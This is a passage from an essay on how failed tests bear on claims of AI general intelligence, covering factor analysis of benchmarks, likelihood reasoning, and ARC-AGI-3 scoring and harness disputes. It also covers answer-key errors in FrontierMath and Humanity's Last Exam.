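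Systems with the same average can also be quite different. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 recent models on several aspects of teamwork and found that models with similar overall scores could have very different strengths. Dhar and colleagues make a related point about difficulty. Two systems might each solve half of a set of tasks, one by solving all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, and the other by solving half of each. The first system's failures are much easier to predict.

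Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality by how closely a system's successes cluster around one level of difficulty. This captures predictability, but oddly, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is more general by their formula than one that solves every task up to difficulty 4. The measure also requires a difficulty scale that suits both machines and people, and it isn't clear that one exists.

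### One capability or several

If one underlying capability explains most test results, a failure on one test is evidence about many others. If the results reflect several separate capabilities, the failure may show only that one of them is weak. Researchers study this with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together.

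*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied factor analysis to a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu found one factor using a statistical rule chosen in advance. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

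Scores may rise together partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. This could happen even if the underlying abilities were separate, just as children's height and vocabulary both increase with age. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu adjusted for it, the factor's share fell to 59.6 percent, but with only 96 configurations, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

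Zhu then used models' scores on the other benchmarks to predict their scores on four that imitate paid work. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. This improvement was small but statistically clear under the methods that predicted best, though under another family of methods the average predicted better. Zhu concludes that a single number captures most of the differences between models but misses something useful.

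Other studies found different numbers of factors. Zhu cites an earlier paper by Burnell and three others that found three factors in 29 models, and a 2026 paper by Aviya Maimon and colleagues that found eight in 60. The studies used different benchmarks and rules for deciding which factors to keep, so their counts aren't directly comparable.

The data is also incomplete. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collected results for 39 models from 2019 to 2025, but only 19 of them had scores on all five of the paper's core benchmarks. Early models had no scores on benchmarks that were introduced later, and developers had often stopped running the old benchmarks on later models.

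Because the correlations are so strong, a single index can still be useful for ranking models. On the index of Epoch AI, a research institute, GPT-4 scores about 126 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores about 162. But factor analysis relies on differences between models, and a test that every model fails completely produces none. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, so comparing them can't show whether that ability correlates with the others. The evidence for a single capability comes from tests that at least some models partly pass, so it doesn't show what a failure means on a test that no model can do.

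### How far a failure should change our minds

A failed test is evidence that a system is not general if systems that aren't general are more likely to fail it than systems that are. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more likely they are to fail. We multiply our earlier odds that the system is not general by this ratio to get our odds after the failure.

Suppose we initially think a system is equally likely to be general or not. It then fails test T, which a general system would fail with probability 0.2 and a non-general one with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.2 = 4.75, so the odds that the system is not general rise from 1:1 to 4.75:1, which is a probability of 4.75/5.75, or about 83 percent.

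The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The 0.2 has to cover every reason a general system might fail, including a bad prompt or a faulty answer key. If we raise it to 0.5 because we doubt the test, the result drops to 66 percent. If the test is so hard that a general system would fail it 99 percent of the time, a failure leaves us at about 50 percent, where we started.

People's results are a rough guide to how often a general system would fail. Only about one participant in forty failed the attention check on the simplest grid puzzles, which suggests a probability far below 0.2. But people are only one kind of general intelligence, and a machine might fail for reasons that don't affect them. How often a non-general system would fail is just as uncertain. The hand-built program that could do nothing but grid puzzles solved 81 percent of the simplest ones, so a non-general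 system can have a good chance of passing a test it was built for.

What we should conclude also depends on how confident we were before the test. If we were 99.9 percent sure that a university student was generally intelligent, the same failure would leave us about 99.5 percent sure. This is why nobody changed their mind about human intelligence when students lost to Ayumu the chimpanzee. Someone who was 90 percent sure that GPT-4 was not general would become about 98 percent sure.

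A second failure raises the probability from 83 to about 96 percent if it is independent of the first. Failures often aren't independent. If a model fails two sets of puzzles because it can't read grids from pictures, the second failure adds almost no evidence. The calculation also treats generality as something a system either has or lacks. If generality comes in degrees, a failure should lower our estimate of how general the system is, by an amount that still depends on how probable the failure was at each level of generality.

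### Choosing tests that models fail

The 83 percent figure assumes that the critic chose T without knowing how the model would do. Suppose instead that the critic tries ten independent tests of the same quality and reports one that the model failed. A general model has a 0.8 chance of passing each test, so it passes all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The critic will therefore find at least one failure about 89 percent of the time if the model is general, and practically always if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, which raises the probability that the model is not general from 50 to about 53 percent.

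| Tests tried before reporting a failure | Chance of finding one if the system is general | Probability that it is not general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

The evidence is weak because the critic left out the other results. If the model had failed only two of the ten tests, the full record would be overwhelming evidence that it is general, since we would expect a non-general model to fail nine or ten.

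The search can be unintentional. Many thousands of people try out a new chatbot, and they tend to share its amusing failures. People heard about the letters in "strawberry" because chatbots miscounted them, while hardly anyone posted the simple questions that the same chatbots got right. Researchers also search for failures on purpose, as they did when they built GAIA and the ARC-AGI tests. A failure is much less surprising when someone was looking for it, even if they had good reasons to look.

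### When a chosen test is still informative

A critic can avoid much of this problem by fixing the test, the pass mark and the number of attempts before running the model. Zhu similarly set a threshold in advance, predicting that adjusting for release date would lower the main factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9, and Zhu reported that the prediction had failed. Someone who set the threshold after seeing the result could easily have chosen 14 and reported success.

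New questions help in a different way, by showing whether the earlier failures were bad luck. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and its answers vary from one attempt to the next. A critic who keeps only the 400 or so that it got wrong can report a score of zero, but if the model took those 400 questions again, it would get about 240 right. The critic should therefore write new questions of the same kind and test the model on those. If it still fails, the weakness is real. But the critic also chose the kind of question. A general system could have a real weakness, and a long enough search would probably find it, so we shouldn't go all the way back to 83 percent.

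A test can be more informative about models whose results weren't used to choose it. If a critic picked a test in 2023 because GPT-4 failed it, a failure by a very different system is much closer to a result that nobody knew in advance. A later language model's failure may add less evidence than it seems to, because similar training may have given it the same weaknesses as GPT-4. Passes also need careful interpretation, because developers may have trained their models on the test by then.

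## The ARC-AGI tests, made to be easy for people and hard for AI

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, and the ARC Prize foundation has since released two more. For each test, the designers looked for tasks that people could do and the best AI systems could not. The series is probably the longest-running trial of the idea that such failures show a lack of general intelligence. By November 2026, one model had scored above 95 percent on all three tests.

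### Testing learning instead of skill

Chollet thinks developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in knowledge or giving it large amounts of practice. He designed the tests to prevent developers from raising scores in either way.

To limit how much built-in knowledge helps, the puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge. ARC Prize explains that people have this knowledge at birth or pick it up very early with little teaching. It includes the idea that an object stays the same when it moves, and simple geometry such as the difference between inside and outside. The puzzles contain no words, because words would favour whoever had read more. To limit how much practice helps, each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, and ARC Prize keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores private.

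ARC Prize wants tasks that people find easy for a separate reason. It reasons that the human mind is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, so a task that people do effortlessly and machines can't do should reveal something machines lack. This argument is weaker than the one about learning, because a new task tests learning whether or not people find it easy. And designers who search for tasks that machines fail would probably find some even for a very general machine.

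### One puzzle, step by step

The grids in an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can be up to 30 cells by 30, in ten colours. Here is the first pair from an invented puzzle of this kind, written as the numbers a model usually receives, where 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

```
before         after
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0      0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0      0 3 4 3 0
0 3 3 3 0      0 3 3 3 0
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
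```

Only the middle cell has changed. The rule might be to colour the centre of the grid, the centre of any green square, or any space with green cells on at least two sides.

In the second pair, a lopsided green loop sits in the corner of a larger grid, and all five cells inside it turn yellow, so neither rule about centres can be right. In the third pair, the loop has a gap and nothing changes, so green cells have to enclose a space completely before it turns yellow. The test grid contains four green shapes, two of them with gaps. The solver has to produce the "after" grid with every cell right.

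Most people would notice that closed shapes get filled in, without listing the possible rules like this. Memorising other puzzles gives a program little help, because the next puzzle has a different rule.

### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-2 kept this format but made the rules more complicated. A solver may have to apply several rules in order, or treat a shape as a symbol that stands for an instruction. According to ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

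ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block move, find that it stops at a wall, and discover that the level ends when the block reaches a certain shape. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

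The designers tried to make each game new. They considered two games too alike if one program could play both and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. They also had software press keys at random up to a million times to make sure nobody could win the later levels by luck.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
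| Task | find a rule from a few examples | find several rules that work together | work out an unexplained game by playing it |
| Usual time for a person who succeeds | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Score | share of puzzles solved | share of puzzles solved | levels completed and actions used |

### How well people do

ARC Prize designs every version of ARC-AGI to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on that year's contest. How easy ARC-AGI-1 looks for people depends on the figure used. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76 percent on the training puzzles and 64 percent on the public evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize instead emphasises the study's finding that 99 percent of the evaluation puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers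 assigned to them.

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested more than 400 people and kept a puzzle if at least two of the nine or ten who tried it solved it within two attempts. On that basis, it called the test 100 percent solvable by humans. The average person scored 60 percent, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The test would meet the same standard if exactly two people in ten solved each puzzle, but the average score would be 20 percent.

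ARC Prize used a similar rule for the games. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. It invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Chollet wrote on Hacker News that many of them were unemployed or underemployed, and that they were not Stanford graduate students. ARC Prize left out the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games without much effort.

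ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at the 25 public games. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Some of the others might have finished with more time, since ARC Prize asked people to wrap up after 20 minutes. Even so, it seems generous to call a game "easy for humans" when most people don't finish it.

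### How ARC Prize scores the games

When ARC Prize launched the games in March 2026, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, while the AI figure comes from a formula that counts actions.

For each level a model completes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the model took with a human baseline:

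level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores (10/100)², or 1 percent. Under the rules at launch, a level score could not exceed 100 percent. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that try everything until something works. Without the square, a model that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit. Pressing a key just to find out what it does counts as an action, but thinking between moves does not.

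Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The formula gives these scores for a game of five levels:

| Levels completed | Same number of actions as people | Twice as many | Five times as many |
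|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 of 5 | 20% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 25% | 4% |

A model could therefore complete 40 percent of the levels and still score below 1 percent, so the headline score alone didn't show how many levels a model had completed. The models of March 2026 probably completed far fewer than 40 percent. In one of the games, no leading model tested with ARC Prize's own harness had got past the first level even by July.

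People would not score 100 percent under this formula either, because the baseline for a level comes only from people who completed it, and anyone who gets stuck earns nothing for the remaining levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate is consistent with people having finished 42 percent of their attempts.

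In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user complained that comparing 100 percent with less than 1 percent was "basically p-hacking", or choosing an analysis because it gives the result one wants. That seems unfair to the formula, which has a sensible purpose and which ARC Prize published in full, but it is a better criticism of the slogan. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also warned that ARC Prize had not measured people and machines on the same scale.

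### The revision of April 2026

ARC Prize changed the formula on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline for each level had been the number of actions taken by the second-best player, and it became the median number among players who completed the level. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player took 15, the score for a model that took 30 would rise from 11 percent to 25 percent on that level. ARC Prize made the change because luck had affected the old baseline. On at least one level, an early choice that players had to make blindly could rule out the shortest solution.

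The other change raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent. Under the old limit, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not make up for the bad level. The score for a whole game still can't exceed 100 percent, and a model has to finish every level to reach that.

The revision made little difference to the models' scores. At launch, The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score, 0.37 percent, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 percent. In the April version of the technical paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50 percent and Gemini has 0.40 percent. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model was better.

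### Results on the grid puzzles

In 2020 the winner of the first public contest on ARC-AGI-1 solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2023, language models solved only 10 to 12 percent of Chollet's puzzles. Bigger models of the same kind did not do much better. In June 2025, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* reported that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano scored zero.

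Models that reason at length before they answer did far better. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent in December 2024, at about $200 per puzzle. The version in the June 2025 table scored 60.8 percent, at about 50 cents per puzzle. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5 percent. The sharp difference between the two kinds of model is good evidence that ARC-AGI-1 measured something real that many other benchmarks of the time did not.

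Models again scored poorly on ARC-AGI-2 at first, but they soon improved. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3 percent in April 2025. A team from NVIDIA won that year's contest with 24 percent, using a small model that they kept training during the test. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5 percent, above the human average of 60 percent.

ARC Prize suspects that part of this progress came from developers training their models on ARC-style puzzles. A model can write thousands of new puzzles, solve them, check its answers and train on the solutions that worked. With enough of this training, even a private puzzle will resemble something the model has practised. As evidence, the technical paper cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as bare numbers and referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the colours were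 not in the prompt.

This shows that Gemini had seen ARC puzzles in training, which is unsurprising because many had been public since 2019. It weakens the claim that a high score on the first two tests reflects learning during the test, though it does not show how much the training raised Gemini's score.

### The first months of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize had released three of the games early, in the summer of 2025, and held a contest that tested programs on three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture and otherwise explored as widely as it could. It scored 12.58 percent. The best language models scored less than 1 percent the following spring, although on different games. As with the easy grid puzzles in 2023, a system that could do little else scored higher than the general-purpose models.

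ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by two models that had scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. In one common kind of failure, which ARC Prize labelled "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model correctly identified what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. This suggests that the models could interpret at least part of what was on the screen.

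Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent, and on 24 July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it reworded the instructions to invite models to leave notes for their next move. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of them might have done better with the new wording.

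Opus 5's jump to 30 percent on ARC-AGI-3 again raised the question of whether practice explained the gain. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games called Witness, found that the model improved much less on his games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on puzzle games, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that they don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

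### The dispute over the harness

Critics objected from the start that the low scores came from ARC Prize's harness, which gave every model the same short instructions and no tools. ARC Prize argued that a real AGI would not need people to build special equipment for each new task, since ordinary people can play the games without any.

ARC Prize also had evidence that scores earned with special software can mislead. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University had built a harness that let a model write programs to search its own record of past moves. With this harness, Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 percent on a version of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored zero with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that models could read the grids well enough, and that success with a hand-built harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

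The TR87 result does show that the grid format can be overcome, at least in that game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) disagrees about the games in general, claiming in its subtitle that perception governs ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's other conclusion needs more support than these two games provide. The technical paper names three games that the harness builders were working on, and TR87 isn't one of them, so it is unclear how familiar that game was. BP35 is also much harder for people, with only 2 of 14 finishing it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87. The harness may have failed on BP35 because the game was harder, not because it was new.

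In July 2026 OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. If OpenAI's estimate for people is right, the model was ten points behind the average tester in July. Comparing ARC Prize's official 7.8 percent with "humans score 100%" suggests a far larger gap.

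ARC Prize replied that it used one standard method for every company to make the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet, quoted by the software company blog Noqta, would allow general settings that any customer can use, but not a harness built to solve the benchmark. OpenAI's two settings are the kind he would allow.

ARC Prize began to report results from two harnesses when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and a Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning and compacts long records. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

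Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent using the adapter with its reasoning setting turned off, but 62.7 percent using the Standard harness with the highest reasoning setting. She also notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 percent and Astra's 62.7 percent, since both used that harness.

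The same caution applies to the results from the autumn:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | original |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | original, with reworded instructions |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | original, with reworded instructions |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
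| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | not named |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | not named |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not named |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not named |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | not named |

The last five scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that does not name the harness for each model, although ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label the harness for every result. The list gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95 percent, which can only be from the Provider Adapter run. The other scores near 100 may well come from adapters too.

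Many smaller models still fail ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which the American company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The test can still distinguish among models below the top tier, though no longer among the best. Inkling's scores also show that success on the puzzles is a poor predictor of success on the games, at least in the conditions under which ARC Prize tested it.

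### Which score belongs to the model

Astra got both scores, under different conditions, so which one is better to use depends on the question. The Standard harness has an advantage for ranking models from different companies, because scores obtained with an adapter also reflect each company's own system for managing memory.

The higher score seems more relevant to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. A person who plays one of these games remembers why they pressed the last key. If testers wiped a player's memory after every move and left only a notebook, we would not take a poor result as proof that the player couldn't learn. The adapter puts the model in roughly the same position as the human players. It contains no hints about the games, so it doesn't supply the ability the test is meant to measure, as a hand-built strategy might.

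ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. This is reasonable, because a capable system should know what to write down. But a model that fails because it takes poor notes when it can't keep its thoughts has shown a much narrower weakness than being unable to learn. Even Astra's lower score was above OpenAI's estimate of 48 percent for the average human tester, although the two figures come from different sets of games.

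It isn't clear whether the public or the private games are harder. According to the technical paper, the private games are much harder, but according to ARC Prize's testing policy, the semi-private games used for official scores are easier than the public ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public set, 13.3 percent against 7.8, which supports the paper's claim.

In a third arrangement, a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built maze solvers and planning tools for particular games. The human testers had no similar tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

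### What failing and passing mean to ARC Prize

In the technical paper, Chollet and his colleagues concluded from failures on ARC-AGI-1 that language models without extended reasoning could only recall and blend patterns from their training, and could not handle new tasks, even elementary ones. In their view, models that failed the test had no fluid intelligence, meaning no ability to solve new problems on the spot, and reasoning models were the first to show "non-zero fluid intelligence".

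The results support the weaker claim that the older models were much worse at new puzzles than people or later models, though most of the older models solved a few.

When ARC Prize released its data on human players in the spring of 2026, it similarly wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The Decoder reports that Chollet argued on X that anyone who thinks AGI is possible should expect a true AGI to solve ARC-AGI-3, because ordinary people can. By this reasoning, passing is a necessary condition for AGI. In September, after Astra's results, ARC Prize repeated that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI", because the games are small and predictable, have fixed goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

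These statements are consistent, since passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. But if failing the test was evidence against AGI, passing it must be at least weak evidence for AGI. ARC Prize accepts something like this when it calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization".

The "receipt" was weaker evidence than it sounded. The models' scores were low partly because the harness discarded their reasoning, and most attempts by people at the public games also failed. If "ordinary people can solve it" means that two people in ten can, many ordinary people would not meet the condition either.

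ARC Prize had also expected people to need fewer actions than machines, even once machines could finish the games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra had therefore overtaken people on ARC Prize's chosen measure of learning efficiency, but that measure counts only experience within the game. Chollet's own definition of intelligence also takes account of what a system knew beforehand, and nobody can say how much of Astra's training resembled these games.

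Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, announced plans in March 2026 for yearly releases up to a fifth version, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). In late November, ARC Prize's list of results still covered only the first three. Its post on Astra mentions recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems) and open-ended innovation as subjects that a future benchmark might cover. Neither is easy for ordinary people. If ARC-AGI-4 tests them, a model could fail it without lacking any ability that most people have.

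## Why valid tests are getting harder to build

Defenders of language models often say that good tests are running out. ARC-AGI-3 seems to support them, since the best score on it rose from below 1 percent to nearly 100 percent in about six months. The claim can mean that it is getting hard to find tasks that models fail, or that it is getting hard to make tasks that are correct, fair and about the right thing. These are different problems, because a question with a wrong answer in its answer key can make every model fail without being a valid test.

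### How long hard tests last

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem would take a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest would take days. Tier 4, the hardest part, was completed on 30 June 2025 and had 50 problems at the time, according to systems-analysis.ru.

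In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 percent of Tier 4. About 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch normally scores models on the 41 problems it has not published, so Astra appears to have missed one.

The corrections explain little of that rise. Epoch corrected 12 of the original problems and removed 7, which leaves 31 without a known error. If the two or three problems that the best model solved in July 2025 were all among those 31, it scored about 8 percent on the sound problems instead of 5 percent. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI, which makes Astra, helped pay for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

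Humanity's Last Exam has stayed useful for longer. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI released it in January 2025, and it now has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts in dozens of subjects. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that every model scored below 10 percent at first. By late November 2026, 22 months after the exam's release, the best score on its leaderboard was 54.8 percent, with a margin of error of about two points, and the exam could still be used to distinguish between the best models.

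This is partly because many of its questions ask for obscure facts. A refined version, HLE-Diamond, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, which models answer without tools. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, ran it in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 78 percent on reasoning, but 58 and 50 percent respectively on knowledge. The next day, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that a Google model had taken first place.

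A test can stay hard for longer than others because its questions require facts that few people have written down. That makes it useful for ranking models, but not knowing an obscure fact is hardly a sign that a mind isn't general, since nobody knows the answers in all of the exam's subjects.

Other tests include questions that leading models can already solve when the test is released. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions. At its launch, seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis counts only the other 40. Astra already scores 72 percent on those. In September the company also dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its index because it considered the test saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

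Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues write in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Language models drafted most of the report and researchers checked it, but the figure fits the cases discussed here.

### Errors in the answer key

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Of the original 350 problems across all tiers, it had corrected 135 and removed 12, or 42 percent in total.

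These errors could easily have misled someone who used a model's failures as evidence that it was not a general intelligence. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems had an error. If every error had caused the marking program to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 percent, and a critic could have said that even the best system failed more than a third of the problems. Some of the errors were probably less serious, so the highest achievable score may have been above 62 percent.

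A single problem can noticeably change the score on such a small test. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded faults in two problems. The grader had rejected correct answers to one of them from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. The other problem was misstated, and when Epoch reran the stronger models on a corrected statement, only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both problems, which raised its score by about four percentage points, nearly as much as the best total score six months earlier.

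Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions against published research and found that about 29 percent had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

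The 29 percent depends partly on what counts as an error. The exam's organisers found a disagreement rate of 18 percent on a set of health-related questions, and said it would be 25 percent if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. Experts disagree about difficult questions even when nobody has made a careless mistake.

*HLE-Verified*, a corrected edition of the exam, measures how much the errors lowered the models' scores. Seven leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected edition than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had contained an error, which means that many of the recorded failures had been false negatives.

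### Why hard tests collect mistakes

Expert carelessness explains only some of the faulty questions. The usual way of building a hard test also selects for them. A question for Humanity's Last Exam reached human reviewers only if several leading models answered it incorrectly. Experts competing for $500,000 in prizes submitted more than 70,000 questions, and about 13,000 passed this filter.

A question with a wrong answer key nearly always gets through such a filter, because a model that answers it correctly counts as having failed. If 5 percent of the 70,000 submissions, or 3,500, had wrong keys, they would make up about 27 percent of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers.

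The 5 percent is only a guess, but with any starting share the problem gets worse as models improve. Better models fail fewer of the sound questions, while the faulty ones keep getting through:

| Sound questions that models fail | Sound questions that get through | Faulty questions that get through | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 9,500 | 3,500 | 27% |
| 5% | 3,325 | 3,500 | 51% |
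| 2% | 1,330 | 3,500 | 72% |

The two meanings of "hard to build" are connected, because when models fail very few sound questions, most of the apparent failures a test builder finds will be the builder's own mistakes. Reviewers can remove many of these mistakes, but harder questions take longer to check, and a mathematician may need days to check a problem that takes days to solve. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found serious flaws in most of the problems that a strong model kept failing, probably reflects the same effect.

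AI also makes errors in tests easier to find. Epoch's review began with AI flagging suspicious problems, and *HLE-Verified* found that errors were strongly associated with models' confidence in their answers. If a model is very sure of an answer that differs from the key, it makes sense to check the key before concluding anything about the model.

Errors in a test distort comparisons between models less than they distort claims about what models can't do. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Strong models usually all lose a point on a faulty question, so their order stays the same even when their scores are too low.

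### The cost of keeping questions secret

The obvious defence against contamination is to keep the questions or answers private. In version 5 of its index, which combines nine tests, Artificial Analysis gave 60 percent of the weight to tests with private questions or withheld answers. This was the first time such tests had carried most of the weight.

On the new index, the gap between the best model and the best "open weights" model, one that its developer has released for download or promised to release, grew from 3 points to 12. This is only weak evidence that open models had been doing well on questions they had already seen, because the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing tasks, and neither is part of the private 60 percent. The new index also dropped three tests and added or revised several others, so the open models may be weaker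 at the new tasks.

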